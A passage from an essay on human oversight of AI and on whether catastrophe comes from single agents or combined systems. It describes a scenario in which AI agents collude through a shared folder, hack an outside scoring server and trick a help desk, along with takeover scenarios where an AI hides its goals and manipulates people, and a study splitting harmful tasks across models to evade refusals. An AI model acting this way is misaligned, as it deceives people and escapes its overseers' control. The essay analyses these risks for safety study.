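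The form of the advice matters too. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* (Spitzer et al., 2026) found that radiologists performed best when a language model explained its reasoning step by step. They were more likely to follow wrong advice when the model instead listed possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well.

### More work than people can review

AI agents can also produce more work than anyone has time to check. This is easiest to see at software companies, because developers already review each other's work and their tools keep records. A developer submits changes to a program as a "pull request", which colleagues normally read before the changes become part of the product.

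*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI coding tools to double completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the goal in the tenth month, and by then about 90% of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

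| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The typical request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. The median reviewer still commented on about three requests a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled, so human review weakened without anyone at the company having to decide to weaken it.

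The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. The human comments may never have caught much, or AI reviewers may have replaced them well. Alternatively, the measure may miss the damage, since a weakness in the code can go years without causing trouble. He and colleagues treat the figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that the figures don't capture every defect or how hard the code will be to maintain. The company also did not assign AI tools at random. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that the tools raised a developer's output by 46% and that changes across the whole company account for the rest of the doubling.

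Approval can become a habit even when each request is short. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for permission before it ran a command that could change something. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. They may have reviewed the commands carefully and found nearly all of them safe. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command.

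Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command they were shown. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier, which checks each command before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. It caught 800 that testers approved and missed 6 that testers caught. Having a tester check every command after the classifier would have raised the catch rate by only about half a percentage point.

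Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome this result, because fewer interruptions let its agent work for longer. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where none of their own code was at risk. Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose which mode to use, and may have used the two modes for different jobs.

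Many users had already stopped approving every action. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let certain commands run without asking. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent run whole sessions without approval about 20% of the time, and experienced users did so more often. People who supervise several agents also run out of attention. The Irish Times quotes Brian Elliott, an adviser on the future of work, who has learned to run no more than two or three agents at once.

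Users were much less passive when Claude Code showed them a plan for the whole job, rejecting 39% of plans. They may have rejected many because they wanted something different, so this doesn't show that they are good at spotting danger. But it suggests people pay more attention to occasional questions about what the agent should do than to constant questions about how to do it. Anthropic made the classifier the default for most subscribers in August, but still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

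### The moral crumple zone

A reviewer who can't prevent a failure may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist M. C. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the person nearest the machine similarly takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators thought the system had too much water and cut the emergency supply. Early accounts emphasised their mistake, although the instruments had misled them.

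Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that height, pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Elish argues that automation had caused this lack of practice and then handed them control when flying was hardest. The pilots made serious errors, but to avoid them they would have needed training that their employer had not given them.

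The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 shows how this can happen to someone on the loop. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit her. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to US safety investigators, the car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. The software sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact.

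Vasquez had been looking at her phone. Investigators named her distraction as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber for poor safety management and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when they watch automation. Months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

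The driver was partly responsible, since she might well have avoided the crash if she had been paying attention. Uber also faced some consequences, as it reached a settlement with Herzberg's family and later sold its self-driving division. But the driver was the only person to face criminal punishment, and she had not designed the software or decided that one person in the car was enough. A company that expects its operators to take the blame also has less reason to make its system safe without them. This counts against the accountability argument for review whenever the reviewer has a legal duty but little power, though not against naming a senior manager who could have kept the second person in the car.

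### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, used these problems to argue against rules that require human oversight. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors and to know when to override it. Green argued from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot do this reliably.

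If he is right, a rule requiring oversight does harm as well as failing to help. An agency that wants to use a questionable algorithm can answer its critics by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. The rule makes the algorithm seem acceptable without improving it, and when something goes wrong, the agency can blame the official. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial score of an offender's risk when sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. The court reasoned in part that judges remained free to disregard the score. Only evidence of how judges use the score could show whether they actually catch its errors.

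Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. The public and its representatives would then have to review and approve the proposal.

The evidence is more mixed than he suggests. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare workers decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a risk score. A technical fault once gave them wrong scores for some cases. Maria De-Arteaga and her colleagues found in 2020 that the workers were more likely to override a score when it was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault. They could listen to the caller and look up the family's records, unlike the students at ETH, who had only a profile.

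This case supports Green's remedy, since it is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. A harder problem for him is that the approval he proposes can also be nominal. A committee that meets once a month with 40 systems on its agenda is as short of time and information as a clerk with 40 letters. An agency that must prove its reviewers are effective might also drop them instead, which would not satisfy people who value review because it respects dignity or protects against abuse of power.

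### Alternatives to reviewing every case

An organization could send reviewers only the cases where they are most likely to help. Suppose the newer version of the insurer's software can flag the 200 letters where its confidence is lowest, and these contain 35 of the 50 wrong refusals. Reading only those, the doctor would correct 14 errors and add about 5. That would leave 41 wrong letters, compared with 50 if she read none and 58.5 if she read them all, and she would do a fifth of the work of reading them all. But she would never see the other 15 errors, because the software's confidence in those letters was too high for it to flag them. The method would fail badly if the software's confidence were highest where it made the most errors.

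The best evidence for dividing work between people and AI comes from breast cancer screening. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, two radiologists read each scan in the first group, as usual. In the second group, software sorted the scans by risk, and two radiologists read only the riskiest, while one read each of the others. For the second group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with a similar rate of false alarms. The software also marked suspicious areas for them, which may explain some of the additional cancers found. Since at least one person read every scan, the trial doesn't show that it would be safe to leave the low-risk ones unread.

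In a milder version, the reviewer still checks every case but is shown which ones need the most care. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT. The advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. The lights work only if the other models don't make the same mistakes as ChatGPT.

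Organisations that keep case-by-case review can test it by planting errors, as airports do with images of weapons. Anthropic's dangerous commands were a test of this kind, and measured how well reviewers caught errors, which the 97% approval rate could not. Some evidence suggests that planted errors also improve attention. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and his colleagues interrupted a search for rare targets with short bursts in which targets were common and searchers were told immediately whether they were right. The searchers then missed fewer of the rare targets. But expecting more targets also makes people more likely to see one that isn't there, so an insurer that planted errors would need to measure *f* as well as *c*.

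Appeals let an organisation act first and correct mistakes later. The person affected has a strong reason to look for an error and often knows facts that are not in the file. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals to approve care in advance under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance scheme for older people. Insurers reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals. People probably appeal when they have a good case, so the other refusals may have been wrong less often. Still, nearly nine in ten refusals were never appealed, and people who are ill or have little money may be the least able to appeal. Appeals are most useful when the harm can be undone, as it can after a wrongly refused payment but not after an air strike.

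The remaining option is to approve the system as a whole, as regulators approve a drug without checking each pill. A large test can reveal failures that people who see one case at a time would miss. By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals were using a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked its warnings for nearly 28,000 patients and found that the model had missed two-thirds of those who developed sepsis, while raising alerts for 18% of all patients in hospital.

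A test like this would also have stopped Robodebt, if the people running the scheme had been required to act on the result. But approval applies only to the version tested, under the conditions of the test. An update can suddenly change an AI agent's behaviour, and if an agent accepts any task an employee types in, there is no fixed list of cases for the tester to sample.

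## Is the danger a single agent or the combined system?

Testing a system before anyone uses it works only if the testers pick the right system. For everyday failures, this is usually the software, or the software and its reviewer together. Researchers disagree about what would cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of control over humanity's future. Some expect it to come from one very capable AI system, and others from many people, companies and AI systems acting together, even if none of them looks dangerous alone.

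### One system with decisive power

The older picture comes mainly from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It centres on a discrete superintelligent agent, a single, bounded AI system far more capable than people and pursuing its own goals. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. An AI system that can improve its own design could quickly become far more intelligent than people.
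2. Intelligence does not guarantee good goals. A brilliant system could want nothing except more paperclips.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to stay switched on, gather resources and stop people from interfering.
4. The first such system could therefore gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to control the world, and use it against human interests.

Bostrom warned that an AI system with a harmful goal might behave well while it was weak, because people would change or delete it if it revealed the goal too early.

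People are mostly tools in this picture. Bostrom reprints a scenario by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, in which an AI system designs tiny protein machines and orders the DNA for them from commercial laboratories. It then finds someone it can pay, blackmail or trick into mixing the contents of the vials. That person's role is much the same as that of the courier who unknowingly carries a stolen access card.

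Bostrom also considered worlds with many competing AI systems, and superintelligence made up of many smaller minds. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues write in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that concern about deliberate misuse and abrupt AI takeovers has motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI.

### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, questioned the first step in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He pointed out that AI improves through research and development, which companies can automate one piece at a time. One program might design chips, another write training code and a third test the results. Progress could then become very fast without any system rewriting itself.

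Drexler called the outcome comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task with limited time and resources, then stops. A hospital could get superhuman advice on a tumour from such a service without anyone building an agent that plans a decade ahead.

Drexler didn't claim that AI services would be safe, since people could use them to do harm. The market has also moved towards agents, partly because customers would rather hand over a whole errand than connect a dozen services themselves. And services could combine into something that nobody designed. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, cite Drexler when they warn that several simple AI systems might accidentally form a "super-agent" with goals that none of them has.

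### Critch's production web

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI system is the cause. He illustrates the mechanism with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and he catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step.

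In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that advises managers and soon does most of their work. Companies that keep human managers fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than people can follow, until together they can supply everything they need, forming what Critch calls a production web. The companies replace their remaining workers on generous terms and sell cheap goods to the public, so regulators have trouble pointing to any harm. By the time people agree that the companies' aims don't include human survival, people depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The web gradually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need but machines don't.

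Critch then changes the details. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, the banks automate themselves to keep up. The ending stays the same because companies that automate more still beat those that automate less. In a faster version, self-running organisations hire about 100,000 carpenters to build free houses with robots, then replace the carpenters with more robots.

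The swap test gives the same result here for companies and AI systems as it does for people. If one company in the web kept its human managers, a competitor would take its customers and the process would continue. Critch therefore wants both to give AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and to reduce the competitive pressure. He adds that some processes of this kind are useful, such as competition among regulators to find better ways of controlling AI.

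He also tells a story about war that bears on keeping a human in the loop. Two countries each build a system to detect an attack by the other. In one version, the system retaliates automatically. In the other, people make the decision, but they have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A malfunction kills everyone in both versions. Requiring human approval achieves nothing here because the orders leave people nothing to judge. The two versions may not be quite equivalent, though, since people under orders can still doubt an alarm, as Stanislav Petrov did.

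The weakest part of the production web scenario is its assumption that the most efficient companies always win. A reader who otherwise admired Critch's essay objected that large companies can stay inefficient for years and that customers may turn against automation. Those delays could give governments time to act, but the process could still reach the same end.

### Accumulated harm and hybrid superintelligence

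The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event such as the takeover Bostrom described. An accumulative one builds up from smaller harms, such as security weaknesses and damage to economic and political life, until a shock causes a collapse that society can't recover from. For example, a country with working institutions and trusted news might get through a cyberattack that cuts off electricity for a week, while a country where AI-generated fakes have destroyed trust in official announcements might not. The second country's collapse would be due mostly to the earlier loss of trust.

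In Kasirzadeh's account, unlike in the production web, the harms can have unrelated causes rather than one pressure that drives them all. Some may come from criminals and others from ordinary products.

Danny Hillis, a computer designer, argued in an essay in *Possible Minds* (2019) that large organisations are already superintelligences. He called nation states and corporations "hybrid superintelligences" because they consist of people and the information technology that coordinates them. They know more than any individual and can carry out more complicated plans. Their goals depend partly on their members' goals but are not identical to them, and a company does not always serve even its shareholders. On this view, AI makes an existing kind of superintelligence more capable, and the problem of controlling it is centuries old.

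"Superintelligence" may be too strong a word for the abilities of existing organisations. Organisations outperform individuals mostly at work they can divide. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from strong young players. Existing organisations also need people to run them, while a single superintelligent agent might not.

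Evans and colleagues, who work at Google, agree with Hillis that intelligence belongs to groups but draw a more hopeful conclusion. They consider the idea of one godlike machine mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from living in larger groups and from language, writing and law, none of which upgraded an individual brain. They also found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, solved hard problems partly by simulating an internal debate among different points of view, though nobody had trained them to do so.

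They expect intelligence to grow "like a city" and want institutions suited to that growth. For instance, a labour department's AI system might audit a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's system might check the risk scores that a government agency uses. They fear that policies against a single superintelligence would target a technology that may never exist.

Evidence of debate inside models doesn't show that power will be spread out. A model that reasons by generating an internal debate is still one model, and the company that trains it can change it or make a million copies. Past leaps in intelligence happened among creatures that could not copy their brains, so they may be a poor guide to what software will do.

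### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues offer the most developed argument that the combined system is dangerous. By gradual disempowerment they mean the loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture through step-by-step replacement of human participation by AI. At the end of the process, people could no longer command resources or affect what happens to them. The argument runs:

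1. Institutions serve people partly because they need people's labour, spending and consent.
2. AI can remove this need.
3. Competition rewards the companies and states that let it.
4. When people lose influence in one area, they become weaker in the others.
5. Therefore people could lose control of all these institutions, perhaps permanently, even if every AI system does what its owner asks.

The evidence for the first premise comes from economics and history. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour make up about 60% of national income, and consumers do about 70% of the spending. Cafés sell coffee that people like because people can pay for it, and most can pay because somebody needs their work. States have also needed taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers reasons to build schools and extend the vote. Kulveit and colleagues contrast this with states that live on oil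 revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Even the worst dictatorships have needed guards and farmers, which has limited what they could do.

Norway is a counterexample, since it has lived well on oil for decades and remains a democracy. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found little sign that oil had made them less democratic. Pensioners also do no paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still needs Norwegians to run the country, and pensioners vote in countries that depend on their children's work. Neither case shows how a state would behave if it needed nobody. The first premise is plausible but hard to test, because no such state has ever existed.

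The second premise depends on AI doing nearly all kinds of work. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, people moved to others. If AI can also do the new jobs, people may have no other work to move to. The effect could also reach culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out as it lost them, but AI systems could keep spreading one even if it harmed every person who believed it.

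Many economists would object that people can keep their income without working, by owning shares in AI companies or receiving payments from a state that taxes them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that this might keep people rich in absolute terms while their influence shrinks. Suppose consumers' spending starts at 70% of the economy and grows by 3% a year, while all other spending grows by 20% a year because AI-run companies buy mostly from one another. After 20 years consumers would be spending 80% more, but their share of the economy would have fallen to about 10%, so businesses would have far less reason to care what consumers wanted.

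Owning shares may not protect people's position either. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with most of the country's wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But the aristocrats did not starve, and many kept their estates, so the example is better evidence that people could lose influence than that their survival is at risk. Kulveit and colleagues think survival could be at risk later, if AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy.

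This premise is hard to check because the harm may come late. In a simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, then collapse shortly before it takes over the last ones. A decade of rising wages would therefore not show whether their argument is right.

### Competition and the links between institutions

According to the third premise, a company that insists on human oversight will lose to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human soldiers and officials will fall behind its rivals. This pressure appears on a small scale in the software company whose reviewers saw a shrinking share of its code after it adopted AI tools.

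However, competition does not always eliminate safeguards that cost money. Airlines compete on price but still put two pilots in large passenger jets, because regulators in all the major markets require it. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that such rules have to apply everywhere. If only some countries limit AI to keep their citizens influential, the others may end up with the strongest economies. Companies also have more to gain from getting around a rule when it costs them more. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, but the aviation rule suggests that a stopgap can last for decades if its cost is modest and the danger is easy to see.

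*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* raises a different objection, that handing decisions to AI may be good. People are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent, and AI systems that shared our values might govern better, so refusing to give them control could be a grave mistake. Kulveit and colleagues concede that an AI-run state might have less crime, less corruption and better public services, but they worry about what people could do if it later stopped serving them. Patients can reasonably let a surgeon make every decision during an operation because they can leave the hospital afterwards.

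The fourth premise is that the links through which institutions restrain one another can also spread harm. States regulate companies, and voters and the press put pressure on states, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both governments and public opinion about smoking. A remedy in one area can also increase the danger in another. If AI takes most jobs and the state pays everyone an income, people come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

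The tobacco case can also support the critics. Smoking among American adults fell from about 42% in 1965 to less than 15% in recent years, as doctors, courts and governments eventually overcame the industry. That correction took half a century, and millions of people died in the meantime. A similar correction with AI would depend on doctors, jurors and voters still having the power to bring it about, and whether they would is what the two sides dispute.

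The argument also lacks detail. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader asked for more concrete scenarios and more present-day examples of comparable failures. This is a fair complaint, because each premise can be true to some degree without the conclusion following. People might lose a quarter of their influence and no more, for example. Disempowerment becomes permanent only if the losses continue past the point where people could reverse them, and nobody has shown where that point is.

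### Whether aligned AI could represent people

The strongest reason to reject the conclusion is that people would have AI systems working for them. If these systems reliably did what their users wanted, a citizen's system could tell her whether a new law would weaken her position and negotiate for her with companies and officials at machine speed. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that people would then see disempowerment coming and could deal with each problem as it emerged.

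Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates of this kind among their own proposals, but an accurate warning may not be enough. Suppose a factory manager has an honest AI adviser that serves her interests. It correctly tells her that replacing her 300 workers will save the factory from a cheaper rival, and that if every factory does the same, people will lose most of their influence over the economy. She can save her factory by herself but can't prevent the wider loss of influence, so she replaces the workers.

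People could use their AI advisers to reach an agreement that binds every factory. That would require the advisers to be good at helping large groups cooperate, and the owners who profit from automation would have advisers too. Even a skilled adviser also can't fully make up for a client having nothing to offer. An excellent lawyer can enforce a tenant's rights, but she can do less if the landlord can change the law.

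The company that trains an AI adviser could influence whose interests it serves, as could a government, which may regulate what it can say. An AI system could be honest about most things and still decline to help citizens organise against the government that licenses it. The objection is therefore strongest when many people control capable AI systems and nobody can quietly change them all, and much weaker if a few companies control the systems.

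### When a group counts as an agent

Hillis says that companies have goals of their own, while Critch avoids calling his processes agents because he thinks it would cause confusion. Jørgensen and colleagues offer a test for choosing between such descriptions. They treat a group as a collective agent if they can predict what it does by assuming that its joint actions are rational and directed at a goal. The predictions must also hold when someone changes the circumstances, such as the members' incentives. The test doesn't require examining the members' inner workings or finding a shared intention.

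A small example shows that sharing a goal is not enough. Two AI agents must each save a file in an old or a new format. Both want the highest total score, which depends on their choices as follows.

| | Second agent uses old | Second agent uses new |
|---|---|---|
| First agent uses old | 1 | 0 |
| First agent uses new | 0 | 2 |

A single agent choosing both formats would always pick the new one for both, for a score of 2. But suppose two agents each pick the best response to what the other is doing. If both start with the old format, neither will switch, because switching alone would lower the score from 1 to 0. Treating them as one rational agent would predict a score of 2, which would sometimes be wrong, so they don't count as one agent even though they have the same goal.

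The answer changes if each agent instead chooses the format that would give the best result, assuming the other then does its part. Both will then always choose the new format, and an observer can treat them as one agent. So how the members reason about one another can matter as much as what they want.

Conversely, a group can pursue a goal that none of its members has. In a common machine learning design, one component, the actor, chooses actions that a second component, the critic, will rate highly. The critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither is trying to obtain the reward, but together they behave like a single agent that is. An insurer could build something similar by accident. If one program drafts whatever letters a second program rates highly, and the second tries only to predict how much money each letter will save, the pair will save money although neither program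 has that aim.

Collective agency can also be a matter of degree. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries, with each country voting on how much to pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well a model that treated each country as one agent predicted the results. When each country adopted the median vote, the model's errors were 88.6% smaller than those of a simple baseline that ignored the changes. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model did 9.3% worse than the baseline. Whether the same citizens, with the same preferences, looked like an agent depended on the voting rule.

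A regulator could apply this to the insurer by doubling the penalty for wrongful refusals and watching how the company responds. If management raises the refusal threshold, the agent's instructions change, and the doctor gets more time, then the company is behaving as one agent whose goal is to make money. If refusals continue as before because nobody feels responsible for the threshold, that description fits poorly.

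A group doesn't have to be an agent to be dangerous, as the stuck pair and the production web show. But knowing that a group is an agent helps predict its behavior, because an agent tends to find another way to reach its goal when one is blocked. Whether a group is an agent also matters for safety methods in which AI systems check each other. In one proposal, two AI systems debate in front of a human judge so that each exposes the other's errors. This fails if the debaters act as a single agent with an aim other than the truth. The method of Jørgensen and colleagues could in principle help rule this out, but they have so far tested it only on simple models.

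### The case for worrying about single systems

Critics of the collective view say it draws attention away from the main problem. If a capable AI system has a harmful goal, the companies and people around it are only the means it uses to reach that goal. The worker who mixes the vials in Yudkowsky's scenario is part of a hybrid system, but better rules for hiring workers would not remove the danger, because the AI system would look for another way to reach its goal. One reader of Critch's essay accepted that problems can arise without agency, but thought the biggest ones involve it and that the essay distracts from them.

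Another reason to put single systems first is that they may cause disaster sooner. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts most of the argument about gradual disempowerment and expects disempowerment to happen by default, even if researchers learn to make AI systems obey. But he thinks other disasters could come earlier, faster and more dramatically, especially if the first attempt to align a superintelligent system fails. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a rough guess that gradual disempowerment is a tenth as likely as a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

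This disagreement is partly about what counts as a catastrophe. In the LessWrong discussion of Mowshowitz's essay, one commenter said disempowerment was a real problem but not an existential threat by itself. He reasoned that humanity's potential would technically survive even if one billionaire took over the world, killed almost everyone and lived on with his followers and obedient machines. Another reader found this disgusting. Most people would surely call such a takeover a catastrophe, and the AI systems that caused it would have followed their owner's orders throughout.

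If every AI system did exactly what its user wanted, the takeover in Bostrom's account would not happen unless a user ordered it. The production web still could, since each company's software would be doing what the company asked, and so could gradual disempowerment. Making individual systems obedient is therefore necessary if the danger is a single agent, but not enough if it is the combined system.

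Even if the danger comes from a single misaligned AI system, its power depends partly on the institutions in the combined system. With no money, no tools and no access to other computers, it could do little harm unless it escaped or persuaded someone to help. It could do far more if thousands of organisations had already let AI systems handle payments, write their software and choose military targets. This matters less for a superintelligence that could take whatever access it wanted than for systems with abilities closer to those of people, which still need others to give them access.

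### An example with 1,000 agents

An invented example shows where supporters of each view would look for the cause of a failure. A company tests how well AI agents can find weaknesses in computer networks. It runs 1,000 agents on the same model and intends each to work alone on a practice network. The testers forgot to lock a shared folder, and the agents find it and leave notes there for one another. In one note, an agent suggests that a server outside the practice network holds the program that scores the test. The server belongs to another company, and 600 of the agents help break into it.

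The agents are trying to get a good score, and seeing the scoring program would help them. That partly fits Bostrom's third step, in which even a modest goal gives a system reasons to seek access it shouldn't have. But trying to get a good score is far from planning to gain power over people.

A defender of the single-system view could describe the break-in as one flaw repeated hundreds of times. The agents all run on the same model, so training that model never to break into outside computers might stop all of them. The number of agents would then affect only the scale of the damage.

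The shared folder is harder to fit into this description. Each agent can act on what hundreds of others have discovered, so testing one agent alone might reveal nothing wrong. The attack goes ahead even though 400 agents stay out of it, and removing any one of the 600 that take part would probably make little difference.

This still doesn't make the agents a collective agent in Jørgensen and colleagues' sense. To find out, the testers could repeat the test with a sealed replica of the outside server and tell all the agents at the start how the scoring works. If the group then left the replica alone, its behaviour would fit that of a single agent that had wanted to know how the scoring works. If some agents attacked anyway, for a mixture of reasons, the group would look more like a crowd in which people copy their neighbours.

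So far people have almost no part in the attack. That changes if the agents need a password to get into the server. One of them emails the other company's help desk, posing as an employee who has forgotten his password, and a help-desk worker resets it. The system that breaks in now includes the worker, although she thinks she is helping a colleague.

Training the model differently could still prevent the attack, but so could a rule that help-desk staff must phone the employee back before resetting a password. The training would protect every company, but only from this model, while the rule would protect only one company, but from any model or human intruder that tried the same trick.

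## How to assess the risk of a hybrid system

An assessment of the company with 1,000 agents could have covered only the model they ran on, or also the shared folder, the outside server and the help desk that reset a password. The wider assessment takes longer and costs more, so it is worth doing only if it finds dangers that a test of the model would miss.

### What developers test now

Developers mostly assess one model at a time. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) notes that leading AI companies' safety frameworks generally include tests of particular capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas of consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. For example, a developer might give a model a set of hacking tasks and add safeguards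 if it solves too many. Developers also test a model's behaviour, such as whether it refuses dangerous requests or deceives its testers.

The results can depend on more than the model. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, define the system to be assessed as

*S = (M, H, E, U)*

where *M* is the model, *H* the harness (the software that gives the model its tools, memory and permissions), *E* the environment it acts in, and *U* the user or institution that delegates authority to it. They point to coding agents whose performance changed with the commands and feedback available to them, although the model stayed the same. A hired courier fits awkwardly into this formula. He didn't delegate the task, so he isn't part of *U*. Counting him as part of *E* puts him alongside websites and databases, which can't become suspicious.

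Parts of a system that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. In 2024 Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt combined a capable model that refused harmful requests with a weaker model that was more willing. They split a harmful programming task into steps and gave the innocent-looking ones to the capable model. The pair succeeded in 43% of attempts, while neither model alone succeeded in more than 3%.

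Hired people can fill gaps in a model's abilities in the same way. A model cannot sign for a parcel or look inside a building, but an agent with a budget can pay someone on RentAHuman to do either. A test that gives the model no money and no one to hire would miss this.

### Failures between agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but fail to work together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In collusion, agents cooperate where they should compete, for example by keeping prices high. The same failures can involve people. The insurer's agent and doctor miscoordinate if the agent leaves out the scan and the doctor assumes there wasn't one.

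Hammond and colleagues also describe seven conditions that can lead to these failures:

- agents have different information;
- a small change spreads through a network;
- training or competition favours harmful behaviour;
- agents' reactions to one another form feedback loops;
- agents cannot make promises that others trust;
- a group develops abilities or goals that its members lack;
- connections between agents give attackers new openings.

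They suggest keeping humans in the loop as one remedy for problems with promises and threats, presumably because a person can back out of a mistaken threat. But they also expect agents that act alone to have a competitive advantage over systems with a human in the loop, so companies and armies may remove the human.

Some of these failures have already happened, mostly with software much simpler than today's agents. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, trading programs reacting to one another's sales helped push American share prices down sharply within minutes. Prices then largely recovered. Economists led by Stephanie Assad found signs of collusion among German petrol stations. Where there were two stations, profit margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted pricing software. This evidence is indirect, because the economists had to infer from pricing patterns which stations used the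 software.

The evidence on newer agents comes mainly from experiments. Hammond and colleagues' case studies include driving agents that failed to coordinate, false claims that spread through networks of AI systems, and agents that attacked an overseer without being told to. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested agents that competed for shared resources, passed work down a line and made group decisions. Across repeated trials, the groups often behaved harmfully, although nobody had instructed them to. Such failures are easy to produce in a laboratory, but the trials don't measure how often they occur in companies. The evidence is weakest for groups that develop goals of their own, partly because such a group is hard to distinguish from many agents with the same habit.

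Tests of single agents can probably help predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks between agents, although *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) claims they cannot. For example, a tester could show one agent the kind of note that the 1,000 agents left for each other and see whether it joins the attack. This would show whether an agent is willing to follow others, but not how often one starts an attack or how far the idea spreads.

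### Ten errands and ten strangers

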